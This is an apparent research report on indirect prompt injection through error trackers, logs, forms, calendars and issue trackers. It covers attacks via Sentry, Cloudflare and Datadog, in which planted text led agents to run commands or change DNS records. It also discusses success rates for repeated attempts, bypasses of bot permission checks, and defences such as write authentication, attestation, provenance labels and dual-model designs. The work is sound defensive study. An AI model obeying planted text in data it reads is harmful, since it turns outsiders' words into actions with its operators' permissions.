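The Cline release is the only case known to have harmed people outside a test. Companies that sell agent security ran many of the tests, and they tend to publish the attacks that worked, so the table shows what can happen but is a poor guide to how often it does. None of the vendors stopped accepting text from strangers, though Cline came closest by removing the agent that read it.

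### What an agent reader changes

When an agent reads the store, an attacker could harm anything that agent can reach, as the Datadog attack showed, so the danger can grow even if the store stays the same. For example, a web team might have published a Sentry key years ago, after a sensible review. If a developer on another team connects a coding agent to Sentry today, an attacker might be able to use the old key to get into that developer's computer. The public website hasn't changed, so nobody has an obvious reason to repeat the review.

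A person who writes text that an agent reads can, in effect, use the agent's permissions. Jeff Brown, the adviser quoted by IANS, says that once one agent can both read a security log and change production systems, "every field an outsider can write to becomes a command line". This warning is useful but slightly exaggerated, because a command line runs whatever someone types, whereas a model may ignore planted text or refuse to act on it. The outsider's chance of success varies a great deal between models and set-ups.

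Planted text can also do harm after the record containing it has been blocked or filed. A firewall that rejects a request protects the website, but an agent may read the rejected text days later with far more access than the website ever had. The risk lasts as long as the text is stored. A company that connects an agent to five years of support tickets exposes it to everything strangers wrote in them, including text that had no effect when only people read it. Deleting old records early would reduce this exposure, but investigators usually benefit from long retention.

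Text from outsiders also spreads from one system to others. *Emerging threats*, in which the document-software company Nutrient describes false Sentry events in its own error tracker, points out that companies copy such text into dashboards, chat channels and ticketing systems. The copies look internal, and an agent that reads them may have no way to tell that a stranger wrote the text. Deleting the original event would not remove them.

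Even security monitoring can create more copies of planted text. The position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should expect attacks on applications built on language models and record enough to investigate them. The audit log it proposes draws on raw prompts and the documents the model retrieved, which would help a human investigator. But if a company later asks an agent to review the log, that agent will also read any planted text in it, and may have more access than the application that read it first.

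The same paper lists tampering with telemetry as a way to poison live data, and prompt injection as a separate threat. The attacks in the table often involve both, because the false record carries the planted text. A company that assigns data quality and prompt injection to different teams could easily miss the connection.

### How repeated attempts add up

Sending a false crash report or filling in a form takes almost no effort, so an outsider can try many times. If an attack has probability *p* of succeeding each time an agent reads a planted record, and the readings are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* readings is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

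If a planted record has a 1% chance of succeeding each time an agent reads one, the chance that at least one of 100 records succeeds after one reading each is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 records, it is about 95%. If a better model cut the rate per reading to 0.1%, 100 records would give only about a 10% chance, but 1,000 would bring it back to 63%. An outsider therefore has to send about ten times as many records to have the same chance against a model that is ten times more resistant. This is only a small obstacle where a program can use a public key to send thousands of records, but it is a real one where each record needs a new account.

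The calculation counts each time an agent reads a planted record. Many planted records will never be read, since an agent might look at only the ten most frequent errors, for example. But several developers might each ask an agent about the same record, which would give the outsider several readings from one submission.

The weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. Suppose the average success rate is 1% because one wording in a hundred always works and the rest never do. Sending the same wording 100 times then gives only a 1% chance of success, while sending 100 independently chosen wordings would restore the 63% chance. In the *LogJack* trials, one model responded to some records the same way every time, so an outsider would gain more from varying the text than from repeating it.

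The difference could also be between targets. Perhaps one company in a hundred lets its agent run commands without approval, and the attack works only there. Sending 100 records to one company would still give a 1% chance of success, but sending one record to each of 100 companies would give a 63% chance of at least one victim. An outsider who just wants cloud credentials may not care whose they are, so they could have good odds even if each company is fairly safe.

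Sentry also reduces the number of separate attempts by grouping similar events into one issue, so an agent may see 100 near-identical reports as a single problem. A model that reads many suspicious records together might recognise a pattern, and a sudden flood of them might lead staff to investigate. But if the outsider can see refusals and revise the text, each attempt is more likely to succeed than the last. The 63% figure illustrates how quickly small chances add up, and the true figure for a given system could be well above or below it.

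### Why one model scored 0 of 160 and about nine in ten

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command in 160 *LogJack* trials. Tenet reported that its Cloudflare attack succeeded about nine times in ten against Claude Code running the same model, but the two tests had little else in common.

| | *LogJack* | Tenet's Cloudflare test |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | 32 fixed texts, each tried five times | Text for one attack, possibly revised after refusals |
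| Agent software | A simple agent built for the benchmark | Claude Code, a commercial product |
| What the text sought | Wider permissions, stolen data, outside code and similar aims | A change to DNS records |
| What counted as success | The first dangerous command matched the planted one exactly | Apparently, the agent redirected the domain |
| Trials | 160 | Possibly ten; no exact total published |

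The strict scoring in *LogJack*, which doesn't count reworded commands, explains at most part of the gap. Sonnet ran a dangerous command of any kind in only 31 trials (19%). Even if all 31 had served the attacker, the 95% confidence interval would extend only to about 26%, while the interval for Tenet's result starts at 55%.

That comparison is also incomplete, because *LogJack* doesn't include DNS changes in its categories of dangerous command, so its scoring might not have counted Tenet's request as dangerous. A model might also be more willing to edit a DNS record, which administrators do routinely, than to give an account more permissions. If so, Tenet chose a request that a model was more likely to carry out.

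The type of request is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two sources also report different results for running outside code. Sonnet ran none in 90 *LogJack* trials across all three system prompts. Tenet's Datadog attack got the same model to run it, though perhaps only occasionally.

How the researchers chose the text seems a more likely cause. Shah wrote 32 texts and averaged the results across all of them, including those that failed. If Tenet's Cloudflare trials used text that Tenet had already revised in response to refusals, "nine in ten" is the success rate of a text selected because it worked. A model could resist almost every text written without feedback and still consistently follow one that a persistent attacker has refined.

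It isn't clear whether Tenet used the revised text for those trials, because SecurityWeek reports the revision process and the success rate without connecting them.

Claude Code may also have made a difference, because the standing instructions and tools it gives the model could make the model more inclined to finish a repair. Tenet might have let Claude Code make changes without asking for approval, whereas Shah's software intercepted every command. The coverage doesn't describe Tenet's approval settings, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

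The published evidence can't separate these explanations. Running Tenet's text in Shah's agent and Shah's texts in Claude Code, with the same definition of success, could largely settle the matter. Until then, a company choosing an agent shouldn't treat either number as the success rate for Sonnet 4.6. The zero is better evidence about untargeted attempts. Tenet's result is the safer one to plan around for an agent that can redirect the company's domain.

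### Other systems with the same design

Tenet says the pattern extends well beyond the three platforms it attacked. SecurityWeek quotes two of its examples: Splunk (a log-search product) connected to a build system, and Datadog connected to Kubernetes, which runs applications across many machines. Tenet hasn't published a demonstration of either. Nutrient says analytics, crash reporting and support tools have the same problem, because they all accept text from environments the owner doesn't fully control.

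These arguments are based on how the systems are designed. They show exposure, meaning that a stranger's text could reach an agent, but not that an attack would succeed. The table applies the same distinction to seven kinds of system.

| System | Can outsiders write text? | Official agent connector? | Published attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reporting | Yes, with a public key | Yes, for Sentry and Google's Firebase Crashlytics | Yes, through Sentry |
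| Browser monitoring | Yes, with a public token | Yes, for Datadog | Yes, through Datadog |
| Product analytics | Yes, with a public key | Yes, for PostHog and Google Analytics | None known |
| Survey tools | Yes, if anyone can open the survey | Varies by product | None known, but ShareLeak used a similar form |
| Abuse and phishing mailboxes | Yes, by email | Yes, through general email connectors | None known, but Zenity attacked a support mailbox |
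| App reviews | Yes, with a store account | None known, though ordinary programs can fetch reviews | None known |
| Calendars | Often, by sending an invitation | Yes, through general calendar connectors | Criminals advertise tools for it |

Product analytics tools record what people do in an app or on a website. One of them, PostHog, uses a public project key much as Sentry uses a DSN. Spammers used to abuse this kind of access by sending false visits to Google Analytics, so that site owners would see the spammers' web addresses in their reports and visit them.

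An analytics agent often sees totals instead of individual records, which gives some protection. If someone asks which pages were most popular last week, a single false visit won't appear in the answer. But an outsider with a public key can send enough false visits to push an entry into the top ten, as the spammers did. Page names, event names and search terms are text, so a list of totals can still contain planted text.

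Survey tools offer less protection because companies use language models on them to read the open answers. A company that wants to know why customers are cancelling has to let the model see what they wrote. A model that only summarises could still be misled, but the danger is greater if the agent can also look up the respondents' accounts or write to them. An internal staff survey is safer than a public one if only staff can open the link.

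Abuse and phishing mailboxes may be the most exposed. Brown, quoted by IANS, includes them with fraud alerts and support tickets in an attack surface "larger than most teams expect". A company sets up such a mailbox to collect hostile messages, so an agent that sorts them can't treat hostile text as unusual. Checking the sender doesn't help much, because trusted employees forward suspicious emails that strangers wrote. If the agent can also delete messages or block senders, an outsider could trick it into doing so to legitimate email.

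Brown's list also includes vendor bulletins, which fit the pattern less well because they normally come from a company the reader has chosen to trust. An outsider would have to impersonate that company or break into its systems, and both are familiar problems with human readers too.

App reviews are less exposed. A reviewer needs an account with the app store, the store may remove a review, and anyone can see the text. An agent that drafts replies usually needs little access to anything else. The risk increases if an agent turns complaints into bug reports for a coding agent to work on. The planted text would then reach an agent that can run commands, much as it could when customers' complaints are copied into Jira.

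Calendars belong on the list because some automatically add invitations from strangers. *Notes from Underground*, a study of criminal forums by the security company Proofpoint, describes an invitation that appeared in the recipient's calendar before they had accepted it. An assistant asked to summarise the day's meetings could therefore read text planted by a stranger.

### Designs that escape

A store that holds only numbers, such as a counter of failed payments or a record of page load times, can't carry planted text. An outsider could still submit false numbers that lead an agent to diagnose a nonexistent fault, but couldn't use them to specify a package to install or an address to write to.

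The owner has to enforce the restriction, though. Many measurements carry text labels, such as a page or browser name. Nutrient received a false event with some of the planted text in its tags, where it imitated permissions for an agent. A program may also keep its numeric store safe by rejecting a value that isn't a number, but make its error log unsafe by copying the value there, as in OWASP's old example of log injection.

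An agent without tools can't cause the most direct harm, such as installing software or changing a DNS record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* quotes Mayur Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, who calls a browser assistant that can only summarise "low-risk". That seems right for a person skimming a web page, but it is less true of a security assistant whose summary determines whether anyone investigates an intrusion, or of Seer, whose analysis goes to an agent with tools. An agent that only reads can also leak data if the program that displays its answer loads images from outside addresses, as Agentforce did.

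Some stores are also protected because only vetted software, such as programs on the company's own servers, can write to them. The protection is complete only if the servers never copy a visitor's text into the data they send. Disk-space measurements usually meet that condition, but a web server's request log doesn't.

### Evidence of criminal interest

Criminals have begun to work on indirect prompt injection, but the public evidence shows more preparation than success. Proofpoint found people on underground forums advertising tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with planted text. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Some tools hide the text from people by matching its colour to the background, and others place it in parts of a web advertisement that visitors wouldn't normally see.

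An advertisement for a tool doesn't show that the tool works. Proofpoint calls these methods experimental and says it's debatable whether an agent would process the text in one PDF example as intended. It also says that most criminals still target people, and suggests that they have little reason to change while that works. Proofpoint acknowledges that this explanation is speculation, but it fits the low price and the simplicity of the examples.

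None of the four advertised products is for error trackers or logs. But strangers can already use emails and calendar invitations to put text into data stores that normally only the owner reads. To extend the same idea to enquiry forms or crash reports, the sellers would only need reason to think that enough valuable agents read them.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) provides broader evidence from the public web. It searched monthly archives of two to three billion pages each for known kinds of planted text, used Gemini to sort the results, and had people check what remained. Many of the instructions were pranks or attempts to promote a business. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, and most of these were crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

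The 32% growth figure is hard to interpret because Google doesn't give the underlying counts. The increase could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The search also began with popular prompt injection phrases, so it would tend to miss text that presents a false diagnosis without them, which is the kind that worked best against operations agents. Google acknowledges that its method may miss uncommon wording and that the archive leaves out most social media. It may therefore have found low sophistication partly because of where and how it looked.

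Other companies have found text with clearer criminal aims. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* summarises a report in which Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, counted 22 ways of constructing planted text on live sites and found 24 separate injection attempts on one page.

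The most relevant of Unit 42's findings is a scam page written to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. Unit 42 describes this as the first such case it had observed. Advertising review resembles the stores in the earlier sections because strangers submit material that the platform's own system evaluates. The scammer needs only a wrong approval, so the attack can succeed even if the system has no powerful tools.

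The closest thing to a real attack through telemetry is an incident reported by Nutrient, and it may have been a test. On 3 June 2026, false errors appeared in the company's production error tracker with instructions to run a package whose name resembled that of a Sentry package. An engineer found no trace of the problem online and asked a coding agent to investigate. The agent identified the package as a suspicious imitation and advised against running it. Nutrient's security team then examined the package safely and found that it would have sent out all the environment variables it could read.

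Nutrient treats this as the work of a criminal, but the package's outgoing traffic carried a label naming Tenet and describing the activity as responsible disclosure. Nutrient calls the label fake, as does OSV's *MAL-2026-5563* (2026), an automated security record of a related package that sent data to the same server. Neither source explains why this could not have been a genuine test.

The timing makes a test by Tenet quite plausible. Nutrient saw the events on the day Tenet reported its findings to Sentry, six days before Tenet published them, and VPNCentral reports that Tenet said it had used such labels. An unrelated criminal would have had to copy the attack before publication and choose the name of a little-known company that was studying it. The main evidence against a test is that the package sent every environment variable, which is hard to reconcile with Tenet's statement that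 it gathered restricted metadata and no secrets. Tenet could resolve this by saying whether the package and the server were its own.

If the events came from Tenet, they aren't evidence of criminal use, and they suggest that at least one organisation didn't know about the test. Whoever sent them, the agent's refusal is useful evidence, because published accounts seldom describe failed attacks. But the circumstances favoured a refusal, since the engineer was already suspicious and had pointed the agent at the command. An agent told to clear the whole error queue might have responded differently.

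The clearest malicious uses of the routes in this section's first table are still those on GitHub. Someone planted text in Cline's project before the unauthorised release, and Microsoft saw attempts in other public repositories. Attackers may have used issue trackers first because they get more feedback there than from a private error tracker. But a successful attack through a private error tracker would be less likely to become public.

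## Whether to authenticate writers

Almost every attack so far began when the owner of a data store accepted text from someone they knew nothing about. The obvious remedy is write authentication, which means checking who or what submits a record before accepting it. Sentry reportedly considers its public channel impossible to defend, but owners of other data stores have different kinds of writers and can check some of them.

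### What a check would gain

If each false record has an independent 1% chance of success, an outsider needs to send about 300 for a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. With a public key, a program can send that many in minutes. If every sender needed an account, and the owner blocked each account after ten false records, the outsider would need about 30 accounts. Someone determined to get into one valuable company might go to that trouble, but someone trying thousands of companies would probably look for easier targets.

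Authentication also lets the owner block a single writer. Every copy of an app normally shares the same public key, so revoking it blocks real users along with the attacker. If each writer had a separate credential, the owner could revoke only the attacker's and find everything else the attacker had sent, including text that no agent had read yet.

The most durable benefit of authenticating writers is knowing reliably where a record came from. A company can tell an agent to distrust strangers' text, but the model may not comply. If the data store marks the records that arrived with a server's secret key, ordinary software can pass only those to the agent. Persuasive wording can't get a false report past this filter, because the software checks only the key.

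Authenticating writers can also help against false evidence that contains no instructions, provided outsiders can't easily pass the check. Someone could invent a thousand crashes to distract engineers from a real fault, much as spammers invented visits to fill Google Analytics reports. Removing suspicious text wouldn't help, because the deception is in the number of reports.

### Keys, domains, limits and relays

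A secret key works well when the writer is the owner's own server, because outsiders normally can't access the machine that holds the key. According to Elastic's *Anonymous authentication*, a documentation page for a monitoring product, a store configured with a key rejects records sent without one. But browser and phone apps can't keep a key secret, so an owner who wants records from those apps has to turn on anonymous access.

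A key in a web page proves only that the sender has seen the page or got the key from someone who has. A key in a phone app is harder to extract but has the same weakness. In the forum thread *How does Sentry prevent spammers?*, one person notes that people can extract the credentials from Twitter's official app and pretend that their own posts come from it.

Elastic's arrangement is still useful because it lets a company require a key from its servers while accepting anonymous records from browsers. As long as the store tracks which records came with a key, an agent investigating a server fault never has to see the anonymous ones.

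Many services also let the owner list the websites that may send records. The browser labels each report with the site it came from, and a page can't change that label, so the list stops other websites from sending false reports through their visitors' browsers. It doesn't stop someone who writes their own program, which can name any site. A user made this point in *Client-side logging and security*, another Sentry forum thread. The person who replied agreed that there was no realistic way to prevent it, and suggested revoking an abused key and issuing a new one. Elastic can also check the names of the monitoring library and the service in each anonymous record, but the sender supplies both.

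Rate limits protect the owner's bill and statistics, but they do little about planted text. Elastic can cap the number of anonymous requests it accepts each second from one network address. It warns that a sender may be able to forge the address, and recommends an intermediary server that discards forged claims. Even a far stricter limit of one report a minute would allow 1,440 a day, and the attack on Sentry needed an agent to read only one. If a cap covers the whole project, an outsider could also use up the allowance and shut out genuine reports.

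Some companies would rather not expose their monitoring server. In *Authentication of RUM event post from browser*, Rijash asked Elastic's forum how to avoid this when collecting records from users' browsers. Someone replied that the browser could send its records to the company's website, which would pass them on. This relay hides the server but doesn't check who sends the records, so the reply rightly described it as an option for people who don't care about authentication.

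A relay that forwards whatever it receives can make matters worse, because a trusted server then appears as the writer and a direct submission becomes an indirect write. The relay is more useful once visitors have logged in, because the website can attach an account to each record and block accounts that send false ones. But the website can't attach an account to a crash that happens before login, and the relay can't forward anything while the website is down.

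### What attestation proves

Attestation is a stronger check, in which a phone's maker or app store vouches for the app or device that sends a request. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* explains the company's version, App Attest:

1. The app creates a cryptographic key on the device, and Apple attests that the key belongs to a legitimate copy of the app.
2. The developer's server verifies this and stores the public half of the key.
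3. When the app later sends an important request, it signs the request together with a one-time value from the server.
4. The server checks the signature, the one-time value, and a counter that must rise with each use, so an attacker can't simply replay an old request.

Someone who copied the public key and sent false crash reports from a laptop couldn't produce that signature. An owner who accepted reports only from attested apps would block the simplest form of Tenet's attack.

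Google has a similar system for Android. The *Overview of the Play Integrity API* lists verdicts on whether the app is the unmodified version that Google Play recognises, whether the device is genuine and certified, and whether the user installed or paid for the app through Google Play. Firebase App Check, another Google service, attaches proof from Apple's or Google's system to an app's requests, so that a server can reject any request without it.

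A web page has no equivalent of a certified app, so Google's *Firebase App Check* uses reCAPTCHA Enterprise on the web to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a bot. That would hinder automated floods, but not an outsider who fills in a form by hand.

Attestation can miss some abuse. According to Apple's *DeviceCheck*, App Attest can't definitively identify a device with a compromised operating system. Google warns that abusers commonly obtain valid results on real devices and pass them to bots, and it offers developers a measure of each device's recent activity to help them detect this. The attacker still has to acquire and run real devices, which costs more than running a script.

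An outsider may not need to defeat attestation, however. Anyone can install a genuine app on an ordinary phone and type planted text into it. If the app later includes that text in an error report, the app is still genuine, the phone is still certified, and the signature covers the planted text too. Google's *Integrity verdicts* describes attestation results as information about devices, apps and accounts. They can't show who chose the words in a report or whether they are true.

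Attestation helps more against invented crashes. An outsider who can't forge the app's signature has to make the real app fail, which usually takes more work than writing a false report, and they may be unable to trigger the fault they want to simulate. Developers may have to build this protection themselves, though. Google's crash reporter, Crashlytics, isn't on Google's list of services that work with App Check, but developers can add App Check to their own servers.

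### Indirect writes pass every check

A login service that records a mistyped user name has the right secret key, connects from the right address and runs the right software. It correctly passes every check, even though the name came from outside the service. The same is true of Cloudflare's firewall and the applications that Pasquini and colleagues attacked.

Authenticating visitors wouldn't solve the problem. A failed login records someone who hasn't proved who they are, and a public website's firewall constantly handles traffic from strangers. If a company logged only what authenticated visitors did, it would lose many of the entries its security staff most need.

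Authentication can also make an indirect write more dangerous. If a company has its agent trust any record that arrives with a server's key, the agent will also trust any text planted in that record. Elastic's separation of servers from browsers is a good way to keep browser reports away from an agent, but it doesn't justify trusting everything in a server's log. A safe label would have to describe each part of a record separately, as AIOpsShield's templates do.

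### Accounts show identity, which is different from trust

When anyone can open an account, a project learns very little about a writer beyond a name. The project can easily block a writer's account after misuse, but the writer can easily open another.

A project can instead run its agent only for people with write access. They can already change the code, so they have much less to gain from tricking an agent into doing it. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* says that its Agentic Workflows product applies this limit by default. Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex Action do too, but *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, a study by the security company Wiz, names five other AI components that leave the check to whoever writes the workflow.

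In June 2026, GitHub began a public preview of central rules on who and what may start automated jobs (GitHub, 2026). An administrator can apply one rule to every project in an organisation, which would protect a project whose maintainers had copied an unsafe example.

Exempting bots can defeat a permission check. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes an Anthropic component that checked people's permissions but let through any GitHub App, a type of automated account. Anyone can create an app, and it can open issues in any public project, but the component's design made sense only if a project's administrators had installed every app that could reach it. Anthropic fixed this on 16 January 2026, four days after RyotaK reported it.

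Listing the permitted bots by name was not much safer. Wiz found that Anthropic's component compared only the names, so an attacker could register any listed name that was still unclaimed. An attacker could also make a job appear to come from Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating software packages, which several popular projects had exempted from the check. OpenAI has since removed Dependabot from the accounts its component trusts and now lets projects approve bots individually. Anthropic has clarified its documentation.

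A wildcard setting admits everyone, so it removes the check on who wrote the text. Anthropic's insecure example workflow used one because it sorted reports from strangers, and RyotaK says many projects inherited the weakness. Anthropic's documentation called the setting risky and advised using it only with very limited permissions. But an attacker who obtained even permission to edit issues could alter a trusted person's issue after the check and before the agent read it. The component now ignores issues and comments that someone has edited since the job began.

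GitHub's Agentic Workflows check both who started the job and who wrote each item the agent fetches. According to GitHub's documentation, the default for public projects lets through items from owners, members and collaborators, changes the project has already merged, and items from a few trusted bots. A separate "lockdown mode" in GitHub's MCP server shows agents only content written by people with permission to change the code.

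Checking who wrote each item can keep an outsider's text from the agent even when a trusted person starts the job, but it still depends on maintainers' judgment. A maintainer can admit an outsider's issue by adding a label, and might approve one containing text that GitHub doesn't display, as in the Copilot attack. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* acknowledges that the filter would also admit text from an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account.

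In private projects, the filter treats every item as approved. This is reasonable for what employees write, but if a program copies customers' complaints into a private issue tracker, the filter treats those complaints as approved too.

### What closing a channel costs

A strict gate hides many of the issues that an issue-sorting agent is meant to sort. The example in GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* lowers the threshold so that the agent can see issues from first-time contributors. This still excludes people with no previous connection to the project. GitHub suggests removing the threshold for jobs such as spam detection, as long as the agent's output is reviewed before it is applied.

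Crash reports are also easy to lose. If a company revokes an abused Sentry key, installed copies of its app keep sending reports with the old key. Sentry recommends building apps that can receive a new key without an update, but acknowledges that this isn't always practical. A company that used Elastic and refused anonymous records would receive nothing from browsers.

Attestation would exclude some honest users. One user on the forum of GrapheneOS, an alternative version of Android, reports in the thread *pixel 8 pro failing the google play basic integrity check* that Google's system recognised an app as genuine but did not pass the phone. Guidance from the German Federal Ministry of the Interior mentions another form of attestation that could support Android versions without Google's services, but developers would have to add it. People with unusual phones may also run into unusual bugs,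 so each of their reports could be more useful than a typical one.

Google also limits an app to 10,000 Play Integrity requests a day by default, across all installed copies, and charges for reCAPTCHA Enterprise after 10,000 assessments a month. Developers can ask for a higher Play Integrity limit, but a popular app might exceed the default after a faulty update, when crash reports are most useful.

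A business that required an account would also lose some enquiries. Confirming an email address is less trouble, but attackers can do it too. Checks that run in the background should deter fewer people, and an owner can estimate how many legitimate submissions they would block before enforcing them. Google advises developers to collect verdicts for a while before acting on them, and GitHub's central rules have a mode that shows what they would block.

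The effect on privacy is harder to measure. A system has to recognise a writer later to block them reliably. Google's device recall feature lets a developer store three values about a phone that persist after a reset. Google says the feature preserves privacy, and three values reveal little by themselves. But a login or device key on every crash report would let the system's owner link reports that could otherwise be anonymous.

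These drawbacks are smallest where the owner already knows the writers, such as its own servers or a project's maintainers, and largest where the store is meant to collect input from strangers. In the table, "costlier" means that an outsider can still get planted text to an agent but needs more time, money or accounts.

| Measure | Direct submission | Indirect write | Free account |
|---|---|---|---|
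| Secret key held only by the owner's servers | Prevented, but the store loses browser and app reports | Unaffected | Not applicable |
| Key inside a web page or app | Unaffected | Unaffected | Not applicable |
| List of allowed domains | Slightly costlier | Unaffected | Not applicable |
| Relay through the owner's server | Costlier with a login, otherwise unaffected | Unaffected | Not applicable |
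| Rate limit on the store | Costlier in bulk, unaffected for a single record | Unaffected | Costlier in bulk |
| App or device attestation | Costlier | Unaffected | Not applicable |
| Login with an account anyone can open | Costlier | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Agent reads only text from people with write access | Not applicable | Unaffected if a trusted account or program copies the text | Prevented, unless an exception or a later edit lets the text in |

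## What to change on the reading side

An owner who has to accept text from strangers can limit how much of it an agent sees and what the agent may do after reading it. These read-side controls can act before the agent reads a record, while the model processes it, or when the agent tries to act. Controls that run before or after the model can be ordinary software, which doesn't follow natural-language instructions planted in a record.

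### Labelling text before the agent reads it

Removing outsiders' text, as AIOpsShield does, gives the most complete protection. In an issue tracker, accepting text only from vetted authors can also work. Neither approach suits an agent that must read strangers' text, such as one that debugs a public website. For such an agent, the server can label the text with its origin before passing it on.

MCP would be a natural place for such a label, since the agents in the Sentry, Cloudflare and Datadog attacks all received planted text through it. The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, has no standard field for whether an outsider wrote a tool's result. Its page on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), lets a server label a result with its audience, priority and last modification. The page also requires servers to "sanitize tool outputs", but doesn't explain what that would mean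 for an error message in plain English.

The nearest equivalent is the Model Context Protocol's hint that a tool deals with an "open world" of outside parties. In a March post, the project advises treating anything from outside as possibly untrusted (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool with no hint counts as open, which is sensibly cautious. But the hint describes a whole tool, so a client (the program that runs the agent) can't use it to tell a crash report sent by a stranger's browser from one sent by the company's own server.

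Developers may also understand the hint differently. OpenAI requires it on ChatGPT tools that interact with external systems or create public content. That requirement is based more on what a tool does than on who wrote the text it returns.

In March, according to the Model Context Protocol post, no clients showed these hints when asking a user to approve an action, and most treated the user's decision to install a server as enough evidence of trust. Daniel Vaughan's *The Writes Mode* (2026) describes a newer Codex setting that uses the hints to let read-only tools run freely and to ask before other tools run. But fetching an error report normally counts as read-only, so the agent would still receive planted text without asking the user.

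GitHub and OpenAI have jointly proposed labels for trust and sensitivity. The proposal was still a draft in July, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) group working on hints hadn't decided whether to label individual results. MCP's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next specification, so a standard label is unlikely before then.

WebMCP, a separate standard for tools that websites offer to agents in a browser, already has a label for untrusted content. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends the label for tools that return text from users or other outside sources. Puppeteer, a browser-automation library, makes the label available to client software, according to its *WebMCPAnnotation interface*.

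A label that only the model sees may achieve little, judging by the agents that ignored Tenet's warnings. It is more useful if the client acts on it. The March post suggests that a client could treat a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted data, and require approval for risky actions from then on. In the Sentry attack, a person would then have had to approve the command that the false report prompted.

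Much of the debate about MCP's hints concerns servers that misrepresent their tools. That is a fair worry with an unknown server, but Sentry had no reason to misrepresent its tools, and a standard label would have let its server warn every client. The bigger difficulty is that an agent used mainly for debugging would be tainted in almost every session, and its users would soon tire of the prompts.

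### Training and detection

Training can make a model much more resistant to prompt injection without making it safe from a persistent attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind Cline's issue agent. In coding tasks, attackers who could adapt their text succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

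If the attempts had been independent, a 4.7% chance of success on one attempt would have grown to about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The actual figures were lower, which suggests that some targets resisted nearly every attempt while others gave way quickly. Even so, 63% is far too high for an agent that holds cloud credentials.

Injection detectors missed nearly all the planted text in Shah's logs, and a determined attacker can do even better. Narisetty and colleagues describe a study in which Nasr and others tested 12 published defences, including detectors, special prompts and extra training. The original papers reported almost no successful attacks against most of these defences. When the researchers designed attacks for each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

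OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Chrome for Developers says it is impossible to guarantee safety inside a language model. Better model training still helps because it stops many careless attacks and makes the others harder. But it doesn't justify giving an agent permissions that would otherwise be too dangerous.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

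One alternative is to assume that planted text will fool any model that reads it, and design the system to limit the damage. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives a strict version of this principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees. In the simplest, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In another, it commits to a list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted. The dual-LLM design, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, is more flexible. Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to acknowledge a new enquiry:

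1. A privileged model, which can request tools, reads the manager's instruction but not the enquiry. It asks for the enquirer's email address.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the enquiry and picks out the address.
3. An ordinary program called the orchestrator stores the address under a placeholder name. It gives the privileged model the name but not the address.
4. The privileged model asks to send an acknowledgement to that placeholder. The orchestrator puts in the real address and sends the email.

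An outsider who planted text in the enquiry could make the quarantined model return the wrong address, so the acknowledgement might go to the wrong person. But they couldn't make the agent search the customer database, because the model that chooses the tools never reads their words. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis from November, confirms that an injection can't add a tool call to this kind of agent.

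Untrusted data can still affect the contents of a call that the agent was already going to make. In one of the paper's examples, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which the agent then sends as part of its fixed plan. To prevent this, the system also has to control which data can go where.

The guarantee also disappears if the privileged model reads text written by the quarantined one. A developer might allow this for convenience, for example by having the privileged model read a summary before it decides what to do next. Seer's analysis reached Cursor in much the same way. To prevent this, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues let the privileged model see only placeholders or tightly restricted answers, such as a number or a yes or no.

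They discuss each design's drawbacks case by case but give no benchmark scores, so readers can't tell from their paper how many tasks an agent would fail. For a coding agent, the safest design they consider turns outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to, say, 30 characters. The agent loses the explanations and examples, which are often the most useful part. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also criticises systems with a built-in two-model split for being rigid.

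### CaMeL: checking where each value came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) added control over data with a system called CaMeL. The privileged model writes a short program from the user's request before any untrusted text arrives. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may see it.

Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a security policy to those labels. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (January 2026), which applies the idea to agents that operate a computer, describes these policies as small pieces of code. A policy might block an email containing a confidential document if the recipient isn't entitled to see it.

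Suppose an employee asks CaMeL to answer a new lead and include suitable prices from an internal list. The recipient's address comes from the lead, so it is labeled as supplied by an outsider. The prices are labeled with who may read them. If planted text got the quarantined model to put the whole price list in the reply, a policy could use these labels to block the email. This works even if the model was completely fooled, because the interpreter doesn't rely on the model to judge whether the email is safe.

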